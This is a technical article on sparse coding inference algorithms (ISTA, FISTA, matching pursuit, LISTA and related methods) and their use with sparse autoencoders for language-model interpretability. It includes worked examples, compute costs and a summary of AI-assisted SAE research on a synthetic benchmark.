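The number of dimensions now grows linearly with k, so the earlier k² comes from handling the worst support as well as the typical one. This formula includes its constants, which matter here too. For the same example, with an error of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 15,000 dimensions.

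Vompa also approximates interference as a Gaussian variable and checks this against simulations with 40,000 trials per combination of settings. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. It also gives estimates for layers with fewer than the 15,000 dimensions that the guarantee requires. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, with a million random atoms and 100 features active at strength 1, the interference on a latent has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.7 would then come close to finding the support in one pass, missing about three of the 100 active features and admitting about four of the 999,900 absent ones.

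The result in this example fails if one of the active features has a coefficient of only 0.3, because about 27,000 absent features will typically score higher than it does. It also fails if the active features happen to be the 100 whose atoms are most aligned with some absent feature, because the absent feature will score about 6, while the active ones score about 1.4.

Real inputs probably fall between the random case and the worst case. A language model's features are not randomly oriented, and those that often occur together can have similar directions. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example. Their overlap helps a linear reading when both are present, as they usually are. In a text about Christmas in July, the overlap raises the score of "December" even though that feature is absent.

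## How iterative algorithms find a sparse code

A one-pass encoder scores every atom against the input once, without checking how well the resulting code reconstructs the input. Iterative algorithms rebuild the input from the current code h, compute the residual r = x − Dh, the part of the input not yet reconstructed, and use it to correct the code. The dictionary D stays fixed and there is nothing to train, so, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, the result does not depend on which inputs appeared in a training set.

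Every correction starts from Dᵀr, the dot products of the residual with all the atoms. Some algorithms use these numbers to adjust all the coefficients slightly at each step, while others use them to choose atoms one at a time.

### ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes the L1 objective, ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁. It holds a single code, usually all zeros at the start. For nonnegative codes it repeats the update

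h ← max(0, h + η(Dᵀ(x − Dh) − λ)).

Each step computes the residual and its dot product with each atom, then adds η times that dot product to the atom's coefficient, where η is the step size. It then subtracts ηλ from each coefficient and sets any negative result to zero. If coefficients can have either sign, this last part instead moves each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that this procedure converges to a minimum. The obstacle in the L1 objective is the term ‖Dh‖², which ties the coefficients together. They remove the tie by adding an extra term. In the notation used here, with a as the current code, it is

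(1/2η)‖h − a‖² − ½‖D(h − a)‖².

This term cancels the products between different coefficients, so each coefficient can be solved for separately, and the ISTA update is the solution. The term is zero at the current code, and it is never negative if η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Minimizing the sum of the original objective and this term therefore can't raise the original objective.

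In practice, the loop stops after a fixed number of steps or when the code barely changes. The code is exactly at the minimum when every active atom has a dot product of λ with the residual and no inactive atom has a larger one. This condition also explains shrinkage, since the penalty leaves a little of every active atom in the residual.

The four-atom dictionary shows how slowly ISTA can converge. Its atoms are the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, and the input is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1, 0). L = 2, so the step size is η = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, ISTA gives the following codes, in which the coefficient of d₃ stays at zero.

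| Steps | Coefficients of d₁ and d₂ | Coefficient of d₄ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.531 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.614 | 0.414 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.273 | 0.199 |
| 20 | 0.812 | 0.133 | 0.191 |
| 50 | 0.870 | 0.051 | 0.190 |
| Limit | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.190 |

After one step, the absent atom d₄ has the largest coefficient. The correct atoms then overtake it, but after ten steps, when the objective is only 5% above its minimum, the coefficient of d₄ is still about six times its final value. The objective alone is a poor guide to when to stop, because a code can have a nearly optimal objective and still contain a large false activation.

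The L1 penalty causes the small errors that remain at convergence. These errors are proportional to λ, but a smaller λ does not speed up convergence. At λ = 0.01, the coefficient of d₄ converges to 0.005 but is still 0.106 after 20 steps.

### The first step is an encoder

Starting from h = 0, the first ISTA step is

h = max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ).

The first step of ISTA is a ReLU encoder with tied weights, whose weight matrix is ηDᵀ and whose offsets are all −ηλ. A tied-weight SAE with equal offsets therefore computes only this step, up to a common scale.

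From the second step on, h is no longer zero, and the update contains the extra term −DᵀDh. For a single latent with a unit-length atom, the whole update is

hᵢ ← max(0, (1 − η)hᵢ + η(dᵢ·x − Σⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)hⱼ − λ)),

where the sum runs over all the other latents j. That sum is the formula for interference under tied weights, with the current estimates in place of the true coefficients. If those estimates were correct, the subtraction would remove the interference exactly. In effect, active atoms suppress the atoms that overlap with them, and an atom with a negative overlap gets a boost instead.

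In the example, d₄ has a coefficient of 0.527 after the first step. In the second step, that coefficient lowers the scores of d₁ and d₂ by 0.304 each. Their coefficients lower the score of d₄ by a combined 0.520, which is why d₄ eventually drops out of the code. A fixed encoder row cannot adjust a feature's score based on the other features' coefficients. Networks such as LISTA keep the iterative structure but learn the matrices from data.

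### FISTA

ISTA is simple but can need many steps. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that after t steps with η = 1/L, its objective exceeds the minimum by at most

L‖h⁰ − h*‖²/(2t),

where h⁰ is the starting code and h* a minimizing one. Getting ten times closer can thus take ten times as many steps.

Their own algorithm, FISTA, adds momentum. It holds the last two codes instead of one, and applies the ISTA update at a point slightly beyond the newer code:

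y = h + β(h − h_previous).

The weight β follows a fixed schedule. It is 0 after the first step, then 0.28, then 0.43, and it approaches 1 as the run goes on. The bound on the excess objective becomes

2L‖h⁰ − h*‖²/(t + 1)²,

so getting ten times closer takes only about three times as many steps. The additional work is a few operations per coefficient, which is negligible beside the multiplications by D and Dᵀ.

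For the four atoms, the bounds guarantee an objective within 0.001 of the minimum after about 1,530 steps of ISTA or 78 of FISTA. ISTA actually gets that close in 22 steps and FISTA in 10. After those 10 steps, the FISTA code is (0.843, 0.843, 0, 0.090), which ISTA needs about 27 steps to match. Momentum also makes FISTA overshoot. The coefficient of d₄ falls to about 0.006 around step 15, then rises back towards 0.046. The objective rises slightly on the way, whereas ISTA never increases it.

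FISTA's advantage can be much larger on harder problems. Beck and Teboulle tested both algorithms on restoring blurred photographs, where the matrix in the role of D has some eigenvalues close to zero. On one image, FISTA reached a lower objective in 100 steps than ISTA did in 1,000. On another, without noise or penalty, FISTA needed 275 steps to reach the accuracy that ISTA reached in 10,000. These problems were chosen to be badly conditioned, so the ratios don't predict how much faster FISTA would be on language models.

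### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell and colleagues arrived at the same kind of competition in 2008 from a model of neurons. In their locally competitive algorithm, each atom has a unit with an internal state uᵢ, and the unit's output is the coefficient hᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ). The states change continuously according to

τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)h,

where τ sets the speed and I is the identity matrix. The first term charges each unit in proportion to its match with the input. The second makes the state leak away. The third lets each active unit inhibit the units whose atoms overlap with its own, and subtracting I keeps a unit from inhibiting itself. Units below the threshold have zero output and so have no effect on the others.

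The states come to rest when du/dt = 0. At that point, the dot product of each active unit's atom with the residual equals λ, the same condition that identifies the minimum of the L1 objective. The algorithm therefore reaches the same answer as ISTA by a different path. On a digital computer, advancing the equation in steps of length τ reproduces ISTA with η = 1. On the four atoms, the unit for d₄ charges fastest and crosses the threshold first, and the units for d₁ and d₂ then push it down to 0.046. Replacing the threshold function with one that leaves strong coefficients unchanged removes their shrinkage, but the system then minimizes an objective with a different penalty.

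Vafaii and colleagues' iterative method, BeFOND, combines the same three influences. Each unit holds the log-odds that a feature is present, so inhibition lowers that feature's probability instead of a coefficient.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, starts with an all-zero code and a residual equal to the input. Each step finds the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, adds that dot product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual. The algorithm uses no penalty or step size, and it stops after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

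In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) build an SAE around a version that selects the atom with the largest positive dot product, which suits nonnegative codes. They prove that each step leaves the residual perpendicular to the atom just used and never makes the residual longer. But the residual may not stay perpendicular to the atoms from earlier steps, so those atoms' coefficients can become outdated.

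On x = (1, 1, 0), the algorithm first picks the absent atom d₄ because it has the highest score. It gives d₄ a coefficient of 1.155, which leaves the residual (⅓, ⅓, −⅔), and then adds d₁ and d₂ with coefficients of ⅓ each. No atom has a positive dot product with the remaining residual, (0, 0, −⅔), so the run ends with the code (0.333, 0.333, 0, 1.155) and a squared error of 0.444. This version can't correct its first pick because it can only raise coefficients, and d₄'s would have to be lowered.

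The original version compares absolute values and allows negative coefficients, so it can lower a coefficient, but it still fails on this input. After d₄ it picks d₃ with a coefficient of −⅔, then keeps alternating between the two, and each pair of steps cuts the residual to a third of its length. The code converges to √3·d₄ − d₃, the other exact two-atom code for x, which is excluded only because it has a negative coefficient.

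### Refitting the coefficients

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses atoms in the same way, but after each choice it uses least squares to recompute the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. The residual is then perpendicular to all those atoms, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice.

The nonnegative version also selects d₄ first. It then adds d₁, and the refit gives coefficients of 0.5 for d₁ and 0.866 for d₄, with a squared error of 0.5. If the limit is two atoms, the algorithm stops there, although d₁ and d₂ would have given no error. If a third atom is allowed, it adds d₂, and the refit returns exactly (1, 1, 0, 0). The wrong atom, d₄, remains selected with a coefficient of zero.

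The algorithm recovers here only because it can pick one more atom than the input contains and the input has no noise. Noise could have left d₄ with a small coefficient after the refit. The version that compares absolute values doesn't recover. It picks d₄ and d₃, which reconstruct x perfectly, and then stops.

Gradient pursuit replaces the full refit with an approximation that takes less computation. Blumensath and Davies's *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions* (2007), which preceded their article *Gradient Pursuits* (2008), describes several algorithms of this kind. After choosing an atom, the simplest one computes the dot product of the residual r with each atom chosen so far and uses these dot products as the direction in which to move the chosen atoms' coefficients. If g is the vector of these dot products, with zeros for all other atoms, then a step of size 1 changes the reconstruction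 by c = Dg, and the best step size is (r·c)/(c·c).

The table compares the three algorithms on the four-atom example, always choosing the largest positive dot product.

| | Matching pursuit | Gradient pursuit | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one atom | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Squared error, two atoms | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Squared error, three atoms | 0.444 | 0.259 | 0 |
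| Final coefficient of d₄ | 1.155 | 0.770 | 0 |

By the third step, gradient pursuit has begun to remove d₄, and more steps on the same three atoms would bring it to the exact answer. Blumensath and Davies found a similar ordering in a larger test with 1,000 random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, where each signal combined 64 atoms. Gradient pursuit had lower errors than matching pursuit at the same number of atoms, and over a wide range its errors were close to those of orthogonal matching pursuit. A version that also uses the previous direction came closer still.

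*Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of related optimization algorithms, compares generalized forms of matching pursuit with and without a full refit. Refitting gives much sparser results but usually makes convergence slower in wall-clock time.

### Different methods have different errors

"Full sparse inference" can therefore mean several procedures that return different codes for the same input and dictionary. ISTA, FISTA and the locally competitive algorithm approach the minimum of the L1 objective. Matching pursuit and its refitted versions try to find the code with the lowest error using at most k atoms (the L0 problem), but their greedy choices may not find it.

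Even perfect solvers for the two problems would return different codes for x = (1, 1, 0) with nonnegative coefficients, because the correct code is the L0 optimum at k = 2 but not the L1 optimum. Under the L1 objective, the correct code would have a small amortization gap. A gap measured with a limit of two active atoms would exclude the L1 optimum, which has three.

Combining the methods fixes the problem in this example. ISTA converges to a solution that uses atoms d₁, d₂ and d₄, and a least-squares fit on those three restores the correct coefficients, including zero for d₄. The L1 penalty then serves only to choose the atoms. This works because the chosen atoms include every atom that is present. If one were missing, the refit would spread its contribution over the chosen atoms that overlap with it.

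The result of comparing an encoder with an optimizer depends on the objective, the algorithm and the number of steps. An encoder can score worse than ISTA on the L1 objective and still recover the support more accurately. It could also appear to beat an optimizer that ran for only ten steps.

### What inference costs

For a layer with n = 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary with m = 16,384 latents, the encoder's matrix multiplication needs nm, or about 38 million, multiply-add operations per input. An ISTA or FISTA step needs two such multiplications, one by D to rebuild the input and one by Dᵀ to compare the residual with the atoms. The first step needs only the multiplication by Dᵀ, because the code starts at zero. T steps therefore take as much computation as 2T − 1 encoder passes.

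| Procedure, per input | Multiply-adds (millions) | Encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 38 | 1 |
| ISTA or FISTA, 10 steps | 717 | 19 |
| ISTA or FISTA, 100 steps | 7,512 | 199 |
| Matching pursuit, 50 atoms | 1,888 | 50 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 50 atoms | 1,893 | 50 |

These counts assume straightforward implementations. The refitting in orthogonal matching pursuit adds little to the total, because it involves at most 50 atoms, while the search for the next atom involves all 16,384.

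Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, performs roughly two billion multiply-adds per token. For one layer, the encoder adds about 2% to that, while 100 steps of ISTA take more than three times as much computation as running the whole model.

If only 50 latents are active, rebuilding the input takes about 115,000 operations instead of 38 million, which nearly halves the computation in an ISTA step. Storing the matrix DᵀD saves more, because the algorithm can then update the dot products without returning to the input space. With 50 active latents, 100 steps of ISTA would take only about as much computation as three encoder passes, and 50 steps of matching pursuit would take little more than one pass. But far more than 50 latents may be active after the first few steps of ISTA, and graphics processors handle the irregular memory access that these shortcuts require less efficiently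 than dense multiplication. The matrix also takes up about a gigabyte at this width, and more than a terabyte with 524,288 latents.

Vafaii and colleagues avoid storing DᵀD by multiplying by D and then by Dᵀ at each step, so the computation for inference grows in proportion to nm times the number of steps. They use 10 steps per input on Gemma-2-2B and 200 on synthetic data. Training their model takes 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE, partly because their method of updating the dictionary takes more computation.

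The number of steps ISTA needs depends heavily on L, because the step size can be at most about 1/L. For random atoms at this size, L is about 13, so the first step sets each coefficient to only a thirteenth of the amount by which its score exceeds λ. L can be larger for a learned dictionary. If the atoms share a common direction, so that their average dot product is just 0.01, L is at least 165. According to Beck and Teboulle's bounds, that could raise the number of steps needed for a given accuracy about twelvefold for ISTA and three- to fourfold for FISTA. Subtracting the mean activation before training the dictionary may reduce L, since the atoms are then less likely to share a direction.

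## Networks trained to imitate iterative inference

Iterative algorithms take many steps partly because they have to work on any input. Most applications need codes for only one kind of input, such as image patches or the activations of one layer. A network trained on such inputs can produce similar codes in far fewer steps. It can learn by matching an optimizer's codes, by matching the true codes of simulated data, or by minimizing the sparse coding objective.

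### Predictive sparse decomposition

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained an encoder and a dictionary together by minimizing

‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ + α‖h − f(x)‖².

The first two terms are the sparse coding objective without its factor of ½. The third is the squared distance between the code h and the encoder's prediction f(x). The encoder computes f(x) with one matrix multiplication, a tanh and a learned gain for each latent. For each input, the method starts at h = f(x) and improves h by gradient descent on all three terms. It then holds h fixed and takes one gradient step on the dictionary and the encoder.

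The third term trains the encoder to predict the optimized code and also pulls the code towards the prediction. If two codes are about equally good, the pull favours the one closer to the prediction, so the dictionary adapts to codes that are easy to predict.

At α = 0, the code does not depend on the encoder, and the method becomes ordinary sparse coding with an encoder fitted separately. As α goes to infinity, the code must equal f(x), and the method becomes a sparse autoencoder. SAE training therefore never computes an optimized code. The encoder receives only the gradient of the loss at its own output. For a ReLU latent that is inactive on an input, this gradient is zero even if the latent's atom would have improved the reconstruction. In predictive sparse decomposition, the optimizer can activate that atom, and the third term then raises the encoder's prediction for it.

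Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They mention that the autoencoder limit gave good representations when there were about as many atoms as dimensions, but that a finite α gave better features when there were many more atoms than dimensions. They give no numbers for this comparison. SAEs for language models usually have many more atoms than dimensions.

The predicted codes were not very accurate. For 9 × 9 pixel image patches and 64 atoms, their signal-to-noise ratio relative to an exact solver's codes was 3.1 decibels, so the squared error was about half the squared size of the codes. An encoder trained afterwards on the exact codes did no better (3.2 decibels), so the encoder's form probably limited accuracy, not the joint training. The encoder was still more than 100 times faster than the solver, and its codes gave better accuracy than the solver's in an object recognition test.

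### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, blamed the crude predictions partly on a lack of competition between latents. If two atoms are nearly the same, a one-pass encoder activates both, even when one would be enough. They built the competition into the encoder by copying the steps of ISTA, which one can write as

h ← shrink(Wx + Sh), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L.

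As before, L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and shrink is ISTA's thresholding function, with threshold θ = λ/L. The matrix W scores the atoms against the input, and S lets the current coefficients raise or lower each other's scores.

Their network, LISTA (learned ISTA), applies this formula a fixed number of times but treats W, S and the thresholds as free parameters shared across iterations. The dictionary is learned first by ordinary sparse coding and then stays fixed. For each training input, coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time, computes the optimal code h*. Backpropagation through all the iterations then adjusts the network to reduce ½‖h* − f(x)‖².

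The table gives the squared error between predicted and optimal codes for image patches of 10 × 10 pixels. One-pass encoders correspond to LISTA with no feedback iterations.

| Method | Iterations | Error, 100 atoms | Error, 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Trained one-pass encoder, tanh | 0 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Trained one-pass encoder, shrink | 0 | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA | 1 | 1.50 | 2.45 |
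| LISTA | 3 | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA | 7 | 0.52 | 1.62 |

FISTA's momentum has no effect in the first iteration, so the first row also gives ISTA's error. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400 atoms.

Most of the improvement over untrained ISTA comes from training, since a trained one-pass encoder with the shrink function already cuts the error from 21 to 3.29. One round of feedback then halves the remaining error. Further rounds help less when there are more atoms than dimensions. After seven iterations, a third of the one-pass error remains with 400 atoms, compared with a sixth with 100.

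Better codes also slightly improved the classification of handwritten digits. Gregor and LeCun trained a similar network based on coordinate descent and used its codes as input to a classifier. The classification error was 1.66% without feedback, 1.42% after ten iterations and 1.33% with exact codes. They regard differences below 0.1 percentage points as insignificant.

Unlike ISTA, LISTA approximates the optimal code only for inputs like those in its training set, and running it for more iterations than it was trained for need not bring it closer to the optimum. It can also be large, because S has an entry for every pair of latents. With 16,384 latents, S has 268 million entries, seven times as many as the encoder matrix for a layer of 2,304 dimensions. Many of these entries may be unnecessary. When Gregor and LeCun forced about 80% of the entries of S to zero in their own network, the error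 rose only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

### One round of feedback on four atoms

The four-atom dictionary, whose atoms are the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, shows what feedback adds. If at most two features are active, each with coefficient 1, no standard one-pass encoder with a separate threshold for each feature can find the support of every input, but one LISTA iteration can, even with weights chosen by hand.

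Let the first three rows of W be the axes, each with a threshold of 0.577, and let the fourth row be 3d₄, with a threshold of 2. Negative results become zero. S has only three nonzero entries, each equal to −√3, which connect the axis latents to the fourth latent.

| Input | Axis latents | Fourth latent, first pass | Fourth latent, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.423, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d₄ | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
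| d₁ + d₂ | 0.423, 0.423, 0 | 1.464 | 0 |
| d₁ + d₄ | 1, 0, 0 | 2.732 | 1 |

The other inputs follow by symmetry. On d₁ + d₂, the first pass wrongly activates the fourth latent, and the two active axis latents then cancel it exactly. The axis coefficients are still wrong, but a least-squares fit on the selected atoms would correct them. The weights depend on the coefficients being 1. On d₁ + 0.5d₂, for example, the second latent stays below its threshold, so the network misses d₂.

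### What the weights converge to

Chen, Wang and colleagues later studied what conditions the weights of a good unrolled network must satisfy, in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018). They gave each layer its own W, S and threshold, and trained the network to match the true codes of simulated data instead of an optimizer's codes. They proved that if the network's output approaches the true code for all sparse, bounded codes without noise, then in the deep layers S must approach I − WD and the thresholds must approach zero.

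The thresholds have to vanish because a deep layer must leave a correct code almost unchanged. Doubling the code doubles the linear part of the layer but not the threshold, so a layer with a fixed threshold can't preserve both codes. With S = I − WD, each layer becomes

h ← shrink(h + W(x − Dh)).

This is ISTA with a learned matrix in place of ηDᵀ. Chen and colleagues showed that, for sufficiently sparse codes, some choice of weights and thresholds makes the error bound shrink by a constant factor per layer (linear convergence). ISTA's general bound is much weaker, falling only as 1/t. ISTA also uses a fixed λ, although a large λ gives faster progress and a small one gives a more accurate final code. The network can instead start with high thresholds and lower them layer by layer.

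Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, made the condition explicit. They consider all encoder directions wᵢ with wᵢ·dᵢ = 1 and choose them to make the largest overlap with any other atom as small as possible. If μ̃ is that overlap, linear convergence holds for k active features whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ̃),

and the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of (2k − 1)μ̃ per layer. With μ̃ = 0.1 and k = 3, for example, each layer halves it, so ten layers reduce it about a thousandfold. The condition is the same as the one for basis pursuit, except that μ̃ replaces the coherence μ. It can only be weaker, because the atoms themselves are one allowed choice of encoder directions.

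The networks also worked on inputs with more active atoms than the theorem covers. Both teams simulated 500 random atoms in 250 dimensions, with about 50 active per input. No dictionary of that size has μ̃ below about 0.045, so the theorem covers at most 11 active atoms. Networks with 16 layers recovered the codes far more accurately than 16 iterations of ISTA or FISTA.

Liu and colleagues then showed that the matrix W does not have to be trained. ALISTA computes it from the dictionary by minimizing the sum of all squared overlaps wᵢ·dⱼ, again with wᵢ·dᵢ = 1. For the four atoms, this changes the encoder direction of d₁ from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −0.2, −0.2). Its overlap with d₄ falls from 0.577 to 0.346, but its overlaps with d₂ and d₃ become −0.2. The encoder direction of d₄ remains d₄ itself.

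Training then sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer. For 16 layers, that is 32 numbers, compared with about four million in the original LISTA with separate weights. ALISTA was about as accurate as the best network with learned matrices, and trained in 6 minutes instead of about 1.5 hours. In these simulations, the learned matrices contained little useful information beyond the dictionary. However, the simulated features were independent, and learned matrices might help more with real features that tend to occur together. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) describes a successor, NA-ALISTA, in which a small recurrent network uses the residuals so far to set the step sizes and thresholds for each input.

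In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion about W because they trained on the L1 objective, without target codes. They proved that if such a network converges to the minimum for every input, W in its last layers must become proportional to Dᵀ. The deep layers are then ordinary ISTA steps with learned step sizes.

The two results are consistent because they concern different targets, the true code and the L1 minimum. At the true code of a noiseless input, the residual is zero, so a layer leaves the code unchanged whatever W is. At the L1 minimum, the penalty leaves a nonzero residual, and the residual's dot products with the atoms identify the minimum. A layer that uses other directions would move the code away from it. ALISTA's matrix uses other directions, so ALISTA can't solve the L1 problem, and it did not converge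 in Ablin and colleagues' experiments.

Learning only the step sizes can still save many iterations. ISTA's step of 1/L is safe for any code, but a sparse code uses only a few atoms, and the largest eigenvalue for those atoms alone is smaller than L. For a random dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions with 50 active, a formula from Ablin and colleagues puts this eigenvalue at about 1.3, compared with 13 for the full dictionary, which allows steps ten times as long. In their tests with 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, the network that learned only step sizes did best when the penalty was high and the codes very sparse, while LISTA with learned matrices did best when the penalty was low.

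### Learning the dictionary through the steps

All these networks take the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Chen and colleagues built something close to an SAE for a test on photographs, which have no true codes. They attached a learned linear decoder to a 16-layer network and trained both on reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. They also exempted the largest code entries from shrinkage and chose those entries across a whole batch, much as BatchTopK does.

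There are two ways to compute the gradient for the dictionary D when an unrolled algorithm supplies the codes. The classical way treats the code as a constant and accounts only for how D changes the reconstruction. The other way backpropagates through the algorithm's steps, so it also includes the effect of D on the code. The two gradients agree at the exact minimum of the objective, because a small change in the code no longer changes the objective there, but they can differ considerably after only a few steps.

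*Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery* (Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski, 2021) compares the classical gradient for the dictionary D with the gradient computed by backpropagation through the unrolled algorithm. The error of the classical gradient is proportional to the error in the code. Once the algorithm has found the right support, the error of the backpropagated gradient is roughly the code's error multiplied by the error in the code's derivative with respect to D. Both of these errors shrink with every step, so the backpropagated gradient converges almost twice as fast as the classical one.

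Before the algorithm finds the support, errors in the derivative can build up from step to step. In a simulation with 50 atoms in 30 dimensions, the derivatives became unstable for 40% of the samples. Malézieux and colleagues therefore recommend unrolling at most a few dozen steps, or backpropagating through only the last few. They also warn that the training loss measures the dictionary together with its approximate codes. A dictionary can be better than that loss suggests, since one can recompute the codes afterwards.

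The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients, which also biases the dictionary's gradient. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (Tolooshams and Ba, 2021) analyses a simple remedy that keeps the thresholds in the forward steps but backpropagates only the reconstruction error. Tolooshams and Ba proved that this gradient points more accurately towards the true dictionary than the classical gradient or the one from backpropagating the full objective, and training ends closer to the true atoms. The method also avoids the instability that the penalty's gradient causes. Lowering λ from step to step removes the remaining bias.

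These proofs assume that the initial dictionary is already close to the true one and that the true atoms overlap little. Tolooshams and Ba also use the same matrix D in the encoder and the decoder, so every gradient step that changes how the network infers codes also changes the atoms. Their guarantees do not cover an SAE with a separate encoder matrix, which can change independently of the atoms.

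### An SAE with one extra step

Chanin's *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026) describes how the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a loop to raise SAE scores on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, implemented it, trained an SAE and wrote a report. In one round, it found Gregor and LeCun's paper on LISTA and turned the method into an SAE encoder.

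The encoder begins as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, with scores s = W(x − c) + b and a code h = BatchTopK(s), where c is the decoder's offset. It then makes one correction:

r = x − c − Dh,
s ← s + 0.3·Wr,
h = BatchTopK(s).

The correction compares the residual r with the encoder directions and adds 0.3 times the result to the scores, so it can bring in a latent that the first selection left out. One correction takes about as much computation as two more encoder passes. Unlike LISTA, this encoder has no separate matrix S and is not trained on optimized codes. Backpropagating the SAE's loss through both selections trains W and D together.

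Five changes to a Matryoshka SAE together raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained with the true labels, and raised MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One was a LISTA encoder, which Chanin credits with a few percentage points of the gain. Two others changed training, which started with a larger k and gradually lowered it, and gave slightly more weight to inputs with a high loss. The last two blocked gradients between the SAE's inner nested portions and sorted latents into portions by how often they fired.

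With more than three iterations, or with a learned step size or separate encoder weights for each iteration, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Chanin interprets this as overfitting, in which the SAE exploits correlations and accidental overlaps between features. The matching pursuit SAE on the same benchmark also had high explained variance and poor feature recovery.

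The published pseudo-code suggests another possible cause. Its loop subtracts each new reconstruction from the previous residual instead of from the input, so from the second iteration on, r is no longer the unexplained part of the input. In the four-atom dictionary with tied weights, no offsets and k = 2, one correction on d₁ + d₂ still selects the absent d₄. A second correction selects the right atoms either way, but it gives the code (0.93, 0.90, 0, 0) with the true residual and (0.43, 0.70, 0, 0) with the published loop. If the experiments used this loop, their results for several iterations are weak evidence about ordinary iterative inference.

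Commenters on the post worried that the search had tuned the SAE to the benchmark. One pointed out that an AI can try far more ideas than a person, so some apparent gains will be noise unless the final test uses separate data. Another had run a similar search on the same task and reported an F1 of 0.989, using a rule that switches off active latents whose removal would not harm the reconstruction. Chanin agreed that some of the gains were probably noise or specific to this synthetic model, and planned to test the changes on a set of models with different properties.

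In the first trials on language models, the step of 0.3 seemed to break the SAEs, and with smaller steps Chanin could not distinguish any improvement from the noise in SAEBench. Testing a single change properly, with several random seeds and sparsity levels, can cost more than $1,000 in computation.

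## Replacing a trained encoder with optimization on each input

A trained SAE contains a dictionary, so an iterative algorithm can compute codes for it without further training. Inference-time optimization (ITO) keeps the decoder and discards the encoder. For each activation vector x, it subtracts the decoder's offset c and searches for a nonnegative code h that makes Dh as close as possible to x − c. The experimenter sets L0 by stopping a greedy algorithm after a chosen number of atoms, or by adjusting the penalty λ in ISTA or FISTA until the average number of active latents reaches the target.

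The dictionary stays the same, so any improvement comes from the code and directly estimates the amortization gap. A greedy algorithm can miss the best code, so its improvement is only a lower bound on the gap at that L0. ITO can also compare two dictionaries without their encoders by running the same algorithm on both.

### The DeepMind experiments

The method comes from Lewis Smith's note on ITO in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of short research notes from April 2024. Google DeepMind asked readers to treat the collection like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and expected some of it to be wrong.

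The main experiment used the neuron activations of a one-layer language model and a set of SAEs trained with different L1 penalties. For each dictionary, the team computed codes at a range of L0 values and measured the loss recovered. They used gradient pursuit, the greedy method that approximates a least-squares refit after each pick, because exact refitting runs poorly on the processors that run language models. To keep coefficients nonnegative, they picked the atom with the largest positive dot product and set any negative coefficient to zero after each step. The published code uses three dense matrix products per atom, so choosing 40 atoms takes about as much computation as 120 encoder passes.

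ITO generally recovered significantly more loss than the encoders at the same L0, but it did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size. This control matters because if a strong optimizer could reconstruct the activations from any large set of directions, we would have learned little about the SAE from the first result.

The team also found that the best dictionary came from the SAE with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries from much sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit used only a few atoms per input. At 20 atoms, for example, a dictionary trained with about 100 active latents recovered more loss than an SAE trained to use 20. In a simpler test without an optimizer, the team kept the encoder of a high-L0 SAE and set all but its k largest outputs to zero. The results supported the same conclusion.

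The L1 penalty may explain this, though Google DeepMind gives no explanation. If two perpendicular features are both active with strength one, two separate atoms incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single atom pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only 1.41λ. A larger λ widens this difference, which more strongly favors merging features that often occur together. ITO can undo shrinkage in the coefficients, but it cannot separate features that the dictionary has merged.

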